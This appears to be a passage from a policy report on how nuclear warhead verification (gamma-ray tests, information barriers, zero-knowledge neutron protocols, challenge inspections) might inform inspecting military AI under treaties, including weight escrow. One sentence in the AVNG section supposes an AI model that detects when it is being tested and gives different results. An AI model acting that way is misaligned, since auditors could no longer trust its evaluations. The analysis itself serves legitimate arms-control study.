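In July 1989 the Soviet Union let American scientists measure the radiation from a nuclear cruise missile aboard the cruiser Slava, off Yalta in the Black Sea. The Natural Resources Defense Council, which had earlier put seismographs near Semipalatinsk, organised the American team. Moscow wanted to limit nuclear missiles launched from ships, but Washington maintained that nobody could verify such a limit. According to *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues, 1990), this was the first time either government had knowingly let outsiders bring such a precise gamma-ray detector near one of its warheads.

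Each radioactive material emits gamma rays at its own characteristic energies. After about ten minutes on top of the missile launcher, the detector had picked up uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the explosive materials in nuclear weapons. That was good evidence of a warhead, but the reading also revealed something about how the Soviet Union had made it. Traces of uranium-232 implied that some of the uranium had already been through a reactor. There was very little uranium-238, so all the uranium was highly enriched. The detector also picked up weak gamma rays that a thin layer of lead would have absorbed, which meant that almost no heavy metal surrounded the uranium.

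Fetter and colleagues concluded that the gamma-ray measurements revealed no sensitive design information. But the last two findings surprised the American team, so the team did learn new things about a Soviet warhead.

Conditions were also favourable, because the launcher stood unshielded above the deck. A Soviet helicopter detected the warhead's neutrons from as far as 76 metres, while a Soviet team with a large gamma-ray detector on a passing ship did not detect the warhead. The US Navy opposed any arrangement that would let Soviet officials inspect its ships or show the public which ones carried nuclear weapons.

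### Attributes, templates and barriers

Later researchers tried to confirm that a warhead was real without revealing everything else the measurement showed. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston distinguish two methods. Under the attribute method, the two sides agree on a few properties a warhead should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and check each one. Under the template method, the equipment takes a detailed fingerprint of the item and compares it with that of a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. INF inspectors used a crude version of the template method when they compared neutron readings from SS-25 missiles with a benchmark.

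The attribute method is easier to cheat, because a host that knows the thresholds knows which fakes will pass. If Norland and Estmark agreed on a minimum of two kilograms of plutonium, Norland could put slightly more than that in a can, call it a warhead and keep the real one. The template method would detect this fake and could also distinguish one type of warhead from another, but someone must first supply a warhead that is certain to be real.

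Both methods usually keep the full measurement behind an information barrier, so that the inspector sees only a green or red light. Both sides have to trust this barrier, but either could abuse it. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains that the inspector could siphon off secret data, or the owner could rig the device so that a harmless object looks like a warhead.

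### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material, worked on a way to put plutonium from dismantled weapons under permanent international monitoring. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the participants first looked for an instrument that could not extract secrets. They found none, so they chose to measure attributes behind an information barrier.

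They also chose to check only that a sealed container held weapons plutonium, whatever its shape, so even a perfect system would not have confirmed that anything was a warhead. They had considered checking that an item was a real warhead of a particular model, but this raised much greater security concerns and required templates that the IAEA could trust.

The system had to check whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium had less than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, as in weapons, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed threshold. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a design with no hard drives, software that nobody could rewrite, and memory that lost its contents when the power went off. If anyone broke into the system during a secret measurement,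 a "security watchdog" cut the power.

Secrecy made the system hard to repair. Two American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the engineers could not see diagnostic information. Inspectors would have had similar difficulty testing the equipment, because they could use only unclassified samples, which might be quite unlike the secret items.

A Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov finished a version called the AVNG in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended. Since the Russians had built it, the Americans needed reasons to trust it. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) explains that the two sides wrote the specifications together and that the machine also had an open mode, which displayed the full data from unclassified samples. The computer that made the measurements received no signal about which mode was on, so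 it could not give accurate results in one mode and false results in the other. An AI auditor would want the same assurance about a model that might detect when it is being tested.

At the demonstration in June 2009, the Americans did not see the machine in person. They sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site, followed the tests by telephone and watched a video each afternoon. To check that the video was recent, they handed over an unpredictable object each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it on the screen. They also asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave.

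*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) reports that the machine passed every test. A 3.5-kilogram sample of weapons-grade plutonium produced three green lights, and the other samples, including a decoy with no plutonium, each produced the correct pattern. But these were all reference samples, and the operators only simulated a secret item by disguising one of the containers. Thron and colleagues concede that such precautions generally add confidence but do not produce certainty.

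### Britain and Norway build a box together

Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping other states acquire them. In 2007 the two countries began to study whether Norwegian inspectors could still help verify the dismantling of a warhead. They set their exercises in invented countries, nuclear-armed Torland and non-nuclear Luvania.

In December 2010 Norwegian inspectors visited a mock storage site at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The visit went badly, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). The hosts would not provide building plans or explain how the warhead container was made, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals would work or whether someone in the next room could fool the radiation detector. Fire and explosives rules also reduced their time, and they left unsure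 how the building fitted into the dismantling process. The two governments concluded that hosts should ask why each piece of information is secret, because a host that made other arrangements could safely show a treaty partner some of it, such as parts of a site's physical security.

The joint information barrier went better. The UK government explains that the team first designed it around cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in, to avoid exposing weapons information. The finished device was light, ran on a battery and used ordinary commercial electronics. It showed only whether the share of plutonium-239 in a sample was high enough for weapons. The team tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, then improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014.

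Both countries had designed the device, so each knew what should be inside it. But knowing the design doesn't prove that the device used in an inspection matches it, especially if the host has been storing the device. At a 2011 workshop with 12 other non-nuclear states and the United States, participants agreed that the technology still needed major development before all parties could trust it.

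### A measurement with nothing to hide

In a 2014 Nature paper, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method that doesn't need the barrier. The inspector sees all the data, but the data contain no secrets if the host is honest. The method is a physical version of the zero-knowledge proof with the red and green balls.

The equipment shines a beam of neutrons through the warhead onto a row of detectors. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts form a kind of X-ray picture, which would be highly secret. Each detector is a tube of gel full of tiny droplets, and a neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The bubbles remain, so a detector can start the inspection with some already in it. The detectors have no electronics to tamper with.

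As Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, the two sides first agree on a total, N_max, which is the count a detector would reach with nothing in the beam. The host knows how many bubbles, N_exp, a real warhead should add at each position. Before the inspection it secretly preloads each detector with N_pre bubbles, so that

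N_pre + N_exp = N_max

With illustrative counts and an N_max of 1,000, three of the detectors might look like this:

| Detector | Secret preload | Added by real warhead | Total | Added by fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 420 | 1,120 |
| B | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 550 | 1,000 |
| C | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 680 | 880 |

A real warhead produces a reading near 1,000 at every detector, the count both sides agreed on in advance. Neutron counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the count, or 32 here. With the fake in place, the readings at detectors A and C differ from 1,000 by nearly four times that amount, so the inspector would reject it.

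The preload must also vary by chance. If the host put exactly 700 bubbles in detector A every time, only the 300 from the warhead would vary, typically by about 17. An inspector who saw many readings could infer the secret 300 from that smaller scatter. A random preload that averages 700 raises the scatter to 32, as if all 1,000 bubbles had come from the beam.

The host could still cheat by preloading the detectors to match the fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at the last moment which set to use on the item and which on a trusted reference warhead. If both sets fit the fake, the reference warhead fails the test. If one set fits the fake and the other fits the reference, the host has an even chance of being caught in each round. After five rounds its chance of escaping is 1 in 32, assuming the test always recognises a mismatch.

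The inventors first tested the idea in computer simulations of a non-nuclear object containing 7.75 kilograms of tungsten. When they replaced the tungsten with lead, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch the swap more than 99 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a genuine item. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, the slides for a talk by Glaser and Goldston (2015), shows a harder case in which only 543 grams of the tungsten was removed. The inventors also simulated lower-energy neutrons to distinguish weapons-grade plutonium from a poorer grade, because the original beam interacts with different isotopes of the same metal in much the same way.

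### Aluminium and steel cubes

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tried the method in a laboratory at Princeton. In place of a warhead, they used a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood. They used seven detectors and added up ten exposures for each item, which gave an N_max of 1,191. Then they tested an identical pattern and four fakes.

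They scored each item by squaring the difference between each detector's reading and 1,191, dividing by the variation expected from chance, and adding up the seven results. A genuine item should score about seven.

| Item under the hood | Score | Chance that a genuine item scores this high |
|---|---|---|
| Identical pattern | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern reversed | 453 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 133 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
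| One steel cube removed | 88 | About 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 18 | 1.3% |

The first three fakes were obvious, but the verdict on the last depends on the rule the two sides choose. They catch it if they accept a 5 per cent chance of accusing an honest host, but it passes if they want that chance below 1 per cent. Repeating the test or counting more bubbles would make it easier to tell this fake from a real warhead.

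Philippe and colleagues also worked out the odds for larger groups. Suppose the host presents nine fakes and one real reference warhead, with nine sets of detectors to match the fakes and one to match the reference. The inspector assigns the sets at random, so there is a one-in-ten chance that the reference gets its matching set and the host escapes detection. Otherwise the host escapes only if the measurement fails to detect the mismatch. If that failure rate is also one in ten, the host's total chance of escape is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. A second independent round would reduce it to less than 4 per cent.

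The experiment showed that the principle works, though it used one row of detectors, one viewing angle and no nuclear material. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, Kemp and colleagues published a rival method the same year, also based on physical cryptography, which Kemp called "unspoofable".

### When an honest mistake reveals the secret

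The method protects the host only if the measurement goes as planned. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detectors in the example would still read 700, 450 and 200, and the inspector could subtract these from 1,000 to get the secret picture. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) describes how a panel at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, examined this failure and smaller errors. If the warhead sat slightly out of line, its internal edges would show up in the readings. Even errors too small to notice could add up over many inspections.

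Testing the equipment raises a similar difficulty. The inspector would want to see it reject a known fake, but any rejection reveals part of the preload. Shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles would hide where the differences were, though perhaps not everything about them. Glaser and Goldston suggest that the inspector photograph the detectors without developing the film. The host would then privately check the detectors for secret information before releasing them, and the inspector could use the film to confirm that the host had not altered them.

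Cryptographers can repeat a digital proof many times with little effort, but the panel estimated that one warhead measurement could take tens of minutes to hours. It doubted that inspectors could make many more than a few dozen measurements per warhead.

### Where the first real warhead comes from

The Sandia panel's most serious objection was that the protocol proves only that objects match. If every object a state presented were an empty container, they would all match. The inspector therefore needs at least one warhead known to be real, and the panel saw no way to avoid this requirement.

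Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggest choosing the reference warhead at random from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to rely on dummies for its defence. The panel replied that a state expecting the visit could install a fake in advance, and suggested choosing several warheads from a large missile field and checking that they match one another. If Norland had replaced half its deployed warheads with identical dummies, five random choices would all be dummies only about 3 per cent of the time, and Norland would have given up half its deployed force for that chance.

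This is probably the best available answer, but the host would have to let foreign inspectors choose working warheads from missiles on duty, which goes well beyond letting them look at covered objects under New START. Someone would also have to guard the reference warhead against substitution for as long as the treaty used it, and each type of warhead would need its own reference. The panel asked whether a warhead could be compared with a reference from years earlier without keeping the reference at hand, but left the question to future research.

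Cryptographic commitments make AI models much easier to match, but an auditor would still need to know that the first file was the model the military really uses.

### A passport for every warhead

Another approach is to check a state's records of its warheads. Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, proposes a "Warhead Passport", a chain of cryptographic commitments that follows each warhead through its life. Whenever the state moves, inspects or dismantles a warhead, its database issues a new commitment linked to the previous one. The state also supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the change obeys the treaty. For example, it can prove that the warhead has not gone to a forbidden site while keeping the warhead's location secret.

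The other side can occasionally challenge the state to reveal selected entries. Estmark might ask where one warhead was on a certain day in March and compare the answer with its own satellite images. Norland could not rewrite the entry, because Estmark would already hold a cryptographic commitment to it. The system combines American and Russian standards for making these commitments, so neither country has to rely on the other's mathematics alone.

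The proposal is mainly meant for shorter-range nuclear weapons, which are still largely outside formal verification. The United States estimates that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 of them. The team showed a prototype to the State Department in 2023.

The proofs show only that the records are consistent, so they would not reveal a warhead that was never entered in the database and has no passport. Perry argues that states keep these databases accurate because a mistake could mean losing track of a bomb, and that a second, false set of records would be risky to maintain. This is plausible for the main stockpile but less so for a few dozen warheads that a government decided to hide. Perry presents the system as a way to avoid intrusive inspections, but also says that methods for checking real warheads are an important part of any future agreement.

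### Why no treaty uses these methods

Governments have not needed tools for confirming that a warhead is real, because their treaties limited missiles, launchers and bombers, which inspectors could check with much simpler ones. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that on-site inspections under the American–Russian treaties mostly involved simple measurement. But governments chose what to limit partly because warheads were hard to verify. Glaser told the Princeton Alumni Weekly, in *Nuclear Science*, that negotiators had avoided checking warheads partly because doing so might expose classified information.

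The Trilateral Initiative is the best case for separating technical causes of failure from political ones. Its working group reported in 2002 that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification. The parties had largely agreed on how to start at one storage site in each country. Technical disagreements had slowed the work, and a separate American–Russian plutonium agreement in 2000 had drawn attention away from it. But Shea says that the new Bush and Putin administrations halted it. The United States no longer supported the disarmament agenda that included the initiative, and Russia had also lost interest. The two governments called the initiative a success but never put it into practice.

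That scheme failed for political reasons, but it checked only for plutonium in a container. Confirming that an object is a real warhead still poses serious technical problems. A government would be taking a considerable risk by relying on a method that its inventors had demonstrated on metal cubes, and it would still need a trusted reference warhead.

Some of these gaps remain because no treaty has created a demand to close them. In 2015 the American Physical Society's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* reported that there had been little progress since the Nature paper, and little need for it. Goldston described the work as "Wait and Hurry Up". But Britain and Norway needed about five years from the start of their project to their first test on plutonium, and their device checked only one thing. Governments that wait for a treaty before developing the equipment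 may have to sign before it is ready.

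## Proposals for an international AI inspectorate

Most plans for checking AI agreements would give the work to a new international agency, usually modelled on the IAEA. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon 2026) argues that people who borrow from nuclear history tend to confuse two jobs. The IAEA checks that a state's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, and tries to notice in time if the state diverts enough material for a weapon. Arms control inspectors check whether a rival's weapons stay within limits both sides have accepted, as the Americans did at Votkinsk.

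A model that plans strikes is military from the start, so only arms control inspection would cover it. The IAEA does not inspect the weapons of the nuclear powers. Its standard agreement even lets a state without nuclear weapons withdraw uranium from inspection to fuel a submarine. An AI agency with the same powers could visit every commercial data centre in Norland without ever inspecting the model that plans strikes.

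Some of the IAEA's methods might still be useful. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI versions of 24 of them. The IAEA compares what a state declares with what its inspectors find and with what other sources report, so a false declaration has to pass several checks. Krawec thinks researchers could soon build a public database of news reports, patents and company announcements about AI, because they wouldn't need anyone's permission. A confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre would give inspectors more information, but Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no existing authority could demand it.

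### Who inspected under past treaties

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, used an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties used their own inspectors 95 per cent of the time and an international body's staff 4.9 per cent of the time. In treaties among many states, the share for international staff was 47.4 per cent. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of coordinating hundreds of mutual inspections, whereas two states can manage to inspect each other. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

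They see this as a strong precedent for international inspectors under a multilateral AI treaty, but it is weaker than it sounds. The percentages fit 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms and 3 of 61 bilateral ones, so slightly more than half of even the multilateral mechanisms did not use international staff. The figures also count mechanisms rather than treaties, which gives extra weight to treaties with many kinds of inspection, such as START. For a promise between two rivals, such as Norland and Estmark's, the data point towards the rivals inspecting each other.

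### Three designs

The most detailed design is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. The treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would put the United States and China in charge. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation like the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

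| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state, under a council of the US and China | Probably the US and its allies, without China | Many states |
| Powers of entry | Continuous checks at declared chip sites, plus challenge inspections | Inspections of the largest data centres, in a late phase | Routine visits to top sites, and visits after anomalies or requests |
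| Who receives the findings | The US and China, unfiltered | Participating states, which can withhold chips | Member states, through shared information |
| Military sites | More automated checks and less access for foreigners | No separate rule | No separate rule |

None of the three proposals is meant to limit military AI, but the draft treaty would open much of it to inspection. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. For any run above 10²², which would take 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a week, a state would have to show the treaty's technical body all the code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They could not take any data away, but the technical body could ask for copies of the model, including the finished version.

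Suppose Norland and Estmark held the American and Chinese seats, and Norland's army wanted to adapt a commercial model to plan strikes, using 16 such chips for two weeks. Estmark's inspectors could read the satellite reports and target lists in the training data and refuse to let the training run start. If the run went ahead, Norland might also have to hand over the weights.

Scher and colleagues recognise that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, some of which are large enough to fall under the treaty even though they don't run AI. The draft's article on chip use therefore allows more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security during visits at sensitive sites. They accept that other states might find this unfair. The article on training makes no such allowance. It exempts only activities that the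 technical body's head considers safe, and training an AI system to plan military strikes is unlikely to qualify.

Automated checks could also worry a military. The draft permits switches that would let the council turn chips off remotely if nobody can verify how a state is using them. Both members would have to agree, but an army would still fear that its rival might learn to work the switch alone. Armed forces would probably prefer another provision, which asks states to keep AI chips away from other computers. This would make the chips easier to check and keep inspectors away from unrelated secrets.

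Belfield's agency would see much less. Its inspectors might check only a few randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. The monitoring could involve sending a chip a cryptographic puzzle. A late answer would suggest that the chip was busy with an undeclared training run, without showing what it was computing. States that failed to meet the agency's standards could not import the most advanced chips. The agency's role would be close to the IAEA's supervision of civilian industry. Belfield expects China to stay out, partly because the United States and its allies would fear Chinese espionage, so the agency would leave the problem of rivals inspecting each other unsolved.

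Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose relying mainly on a global network that monitors electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. An anomaly in the data could automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. But armed forces probably use more computing power in a crisis, so an automatic trigger could send inspectors to a country's military headquarters while that country was preparing for war.

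*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes a more intrusive plan with no neutral agency. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and read staff messages, work logs and code. The plan covers companies but not armies, and a company that also supplied its country's armed forces would first have to move that work elsewhere.

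Visiting a site is not technically difficult. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes on-site inspection of data centres as possible now, although it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also lists inspections of military production sites to look for powerful new weapons, and estimates that these would take two to four years to set up. It gives lack of political will and loss of privacy as the likely main barriers.

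### Whether neutral staff would keep the secrets

An inspectorate would have to recruit people who understand advanced AI models. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could afford to close that gap. Paying a hundred inspectors, about as many as the OPCW has, $1 million a year each would cost $100 million a year, which is very little compared with the military budgets of the great powers.

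Inspectors' loyalty is harder to secure with money. Many of the people with the right skills have worked for an American or Chinese AI company and might go back to one. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years of service and loses expertise as a result. A similar limit at an AI agency would regularly force out inspectors who had studied several countries' military models.

Inspectors could come from countries with no leading AI companies. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* recommends Australia for this reason, since it has no laboratories to favour and no advanced programme that a rival's secrets could improve. This addresses commercial espionage reasonably well but military espionage poorly, because an Australian inspector who learned how China selects targets would know something of great value to Australia's main ally. The Lowy Institute also concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see Australia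 as neutral.

The UN inspections in Iraq are the clearest case of a state exploiting an international inspectorate. Most of the staff of the UN commission that inspected Iraq from 1991 to 1998 were lent by governments, which continued to pay them. The CIA penetrated some of the commission's teams, as Coe and Vaynman describe. According to American press reports in early 1999, US intelligence had also used the commission's remote monitoring system to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military for about three years without the commission's knowledge.

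The UN then set up a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but would not trade information for it. This removed the most obvious conflict of loyalty, but the new teams worked in Iraq for less than four months before the American-led invasion of 2003, too short a time to show whether the reform would have lasted.

Hiring independent staff would not have stopped the eavesdropping either, because it relied on the commission's equipment. In the Uppsala data, international bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. An AI agency built around remote sensors would therefore give intelligence services many devices to tamper with, and the inspectors might not notice.

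The draft treaty requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering it. It also requires challenge inspectors to pass on only information relevant to the agreement. These rules can both be followed only if the inspectors leave out everything else before they report. Under these terms, even neutral, loyal staff with clean equipment would protect a state's secrets from smaller countries but not from its main rival.

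Daley proposes a secretariat, governed jointly by both sides, that would receive narrowly defined records of chip use and ask for closer access only when something looked wrong. He thinks trusting the inspector is no substitute for security, so the inspected state would be able to check what the secretariat had collected, kept and passed on. He calls this "filterability" and admits that nobody knows whether it would work against a determined state. It would at least protect a state from a careless or dishonest inspector, which a promise of neutrality cannot do.

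### Managed access and the inspection nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives international inspectors a right to enter military sites. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The OPCW's council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the convention but reversed the voting rule, so that an inspection would need the agreement of the whole council. Inspectors would reach a site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. The United States and China would be the council's only initial members, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory, while other countries could not.

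The Chemical Weapons Convention protects military secrets through managed access, which lets the host hide sensitive items or restrict access to them. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the rules. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present, and ask inspectors to choose a random sample of buildings to enter. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspected violation in another way.

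These rules suit chemical weapons because the evidence is physical. A test that shows only whether a nerve agent is present works much like an information barrier, and chemical inspectors lose little when the host logs off its computers. If the host did the same during an AI inspection, inspectors could not examine the model. Picking buildings at random is easier to apply to AI, and Belfield's random checks of chips and racks follow the same principle.

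Delay also does less harm in chemical inspections. The host may keep the team waiting for up to 108 hours after it lands, while inspectors watch the site's exits. Traces of a nerve agent could well remain after that wait, but an army could delete a model in seconds or send it out through a cable. The 24 hours in the draft AI treaty would be too long for the same reason, though moving thousands of chips out unseen in that time would be hard. The draft would therefore work better for finding hidden hardware than for learning what a military model does.

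No challenge inspection has ever taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), though the OPCW's members have kept asking it to prepare for one (OPCW 2025). Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states do not request these inspections when a great power protects the suspect. An accuser may also have to reveal how it learned of the violation, and if the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim that they cleared it.

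A chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people in April 2018. Syria had belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention since 2013, but *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still described such a request as "uncharted territory".

In January 2026, more than a year after the Assad government fell, an OPCW team visited a Syrian military base to examine undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. The new authorities gave the team the information it needed to travel safely, according to OPCW (2026). AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that by May, inspectors working with the new authorities' support had found dozens of undeclared munitions, including bombs and rockets. Inspectors gained access to these sites because the government changed, while the right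 to inspect anywhere had gone unused. That right may still deter some states from cheating, but it did not deter Syria.

Automatic triggers, which are meant to solve this problem, would remove the need for an accuser. But inspectors would still have to enter the site, and a state with a powerful protector could refuse an automatic inspection as easily as a requested one.

### The biological weapons protocol

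The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have made states declare certain laboratories and factories, including some that worked on defence against biological weapons, and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk and would still not catch cheats. The talks collapsed soon afterwards.

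Commercial secrets had been a problem throughout. Belfield notes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against the protocol in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets. Biotechnology was also harder to inspect than nerve gas. Daley points out that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and it may stand in a factory full of valuable processes unrelated to weapons. Daley adds that the negotiators disagreed about biodefence and export controls, so secrecy was not the only cause of the failure.

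The American concern about defence secrets became easier to understand that September, when The New York Times revealed several secret biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment. The government said the work was defensive and legal. Inspectors would have had to judge the purpose of the work as well as identify the equipment, and other states might have reached a different conclusion.

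Military AI shares most of these difficulties. A data centre, like a fermenter, has many uses, and strike-planning software may contain both a company's trade secrets and an army's targeting data. Inspectors would also have to judge purpose. Norland might train a model on examples of attacks on nuclear command systems to teach it to refuse them, and Estmark's inspectors could mistake the examples for preparation for an attack.

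### What the proposers reply

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty could leak sensitive information and that governments do not yet want it, but they think it is worthwhile because a race to superintelligence could kill everyone. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher argues that nuclear weapons give a state an advantage over its opponents, while a superintelligence with the wrong goals would destroy its owner too. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a state that believes this values the deal more and will accept more exposure to keep it. But a strike planner does give its owner an advantage. Norland may fear an accidental war without thinking that its own model will destroy it, so it would probably accept less inspection than the draft treaty requires.

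AI Frontiers replies that rival inspectors would change little, because AI companies' secrets already leak through departing staff, published research, bribery and hacking. This is persuasive for training methods, which hundreds of employees may know, but much less so for a list of targets on an isolated military network. A government that thought its secrets were leaking would also rather tighten security than admit a rival's inspectors.

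Belfield answers the objection that software is too intangible to inspect by noting that the largest training runs need enormous data centres, which inspectors can find and count. That helps with an agreement about training, but less with a finished strike-planning system, which might run on a few servers in a command post. Belfield also expects an agency to gain powers gradually, as the IAEA did. The IAEA opened in 1957, but its members did not agree on their model for inspections until the early 1970s, and that model still did not cover the nuclear powers' weapons.

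Andersson Sundén and colleagues ask only what inspections a treaty would need, and do not claim that the United States and China would sign one. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the idea of a treaty, and a better inspectorate would probably not change their minds. Panda finds that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, even where the technology was also limited, and expects the same for AI.

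## Depositing model weights and testing them at a neutral site

A state could send something out for checking instead of admitting inspectors to a military base. In a weight escrow, it makes a deposit with a third party so that others can test its model later. The deposit could be the weights themselves, an encrypted copy whose key several parties share, or only a cryptographic commitment to weights that the state keeps. Harack and colleagues suggest escrow for treaty declarations and algorithm code, and the most detailed design described below is for nuclear sites, so applying these ideas to a military model takes some extrapolation.

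### What a state could deposit

The simplest deposit is a full copy of the weights. The draft superintelligence treaty partly takes this approach by letting its technical body ask for copies of finished models. If Norland deposited a copy of its strike planner with an international agency, the agency could test it for years without Norland's help, and Norland could not alter that copy after a complaint.

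But the agency would be an obvious target for Estmark's spies. Harack and colleagues cite a RAND study that found that few, if any, institutions could withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. The agency's own staff could copy the file or run tests that the treaty doesn't allow. Norland could also weaken the arrangement by updating the planner at home and sending new versions late.

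Encrypting the deposit and dividing the key would make the weights harder to steal. In secret sharing, a standard method, the owner splits the key so that a chosen number of shares can rebuild it, while any smaller number reveals nothing about it. Suppose five parties hold one share each, and over the life of the treaty each has a 10 per cent chance of having its share stolen and a separate 10 per cent chance of refusing to use it.

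| Shares needed | Chance that a thief can open the deposit | Chance that refusals block a test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 41% |

Requiring three shares looks best, but these figures hold only if the five parties act independently. If three of them are Estmark's allies, they can open the file together. Norland would therefore probably insist that its own share be required, which would give it a veto over every test. Harack and colleagues describe the same difficulty with keys that unlock AI chips. If all five keys are required and they are kept in five places, every holder has a veto, and an attacker can stop all future use by destroying one key.

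A divided key also protects the weights only while nobody is using them. To run a test, someone has to decrypt the weights, and whoever controls the computer at that moment may be able to copy them.

If Norland deposits only a commitment, the third party has nothing worth stealing. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, describes such a deposit for North Korea, which might fear that a full list of its nuclear sites would give the United States a list of targets. The scheme covers the country with a grid of 151,200 points roughly a mile apart. North Korea makes a separate commitment for each point, either describing a site or recording that there is none. A formula combines these commitments in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one short string is left. North Korean diplomats could bring that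 string to the talks on a piece of paper.

North Korea could later reveal one site to inspectors and prove that the site had been on the original list, without revealing any others. If the United States suspected a site, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to show that it had declared the site from the start or accept a special inspection.

Norland could commit in the same way to each version of its strike planner and each computer allowed to run it, and Estmark could ask about them one at a time. But Norland would still hold the weights, so it could refuse to produce them or claim to have lost them. It could also have committed to a harmless model instead. Harack and colleagues warn that an escrow that nobody checks could contain a lie, and they would prefer that the entries to check be chosen at random or by the other side. They also suggest starting with a long delay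 between commitment and disclosure and gradually shortening it.

A military would probably accept a commitment more readily than either of the other deposits. But someone would still have to test the real weights on a computer that both sides trust.

### Hiding data from the computer's operator

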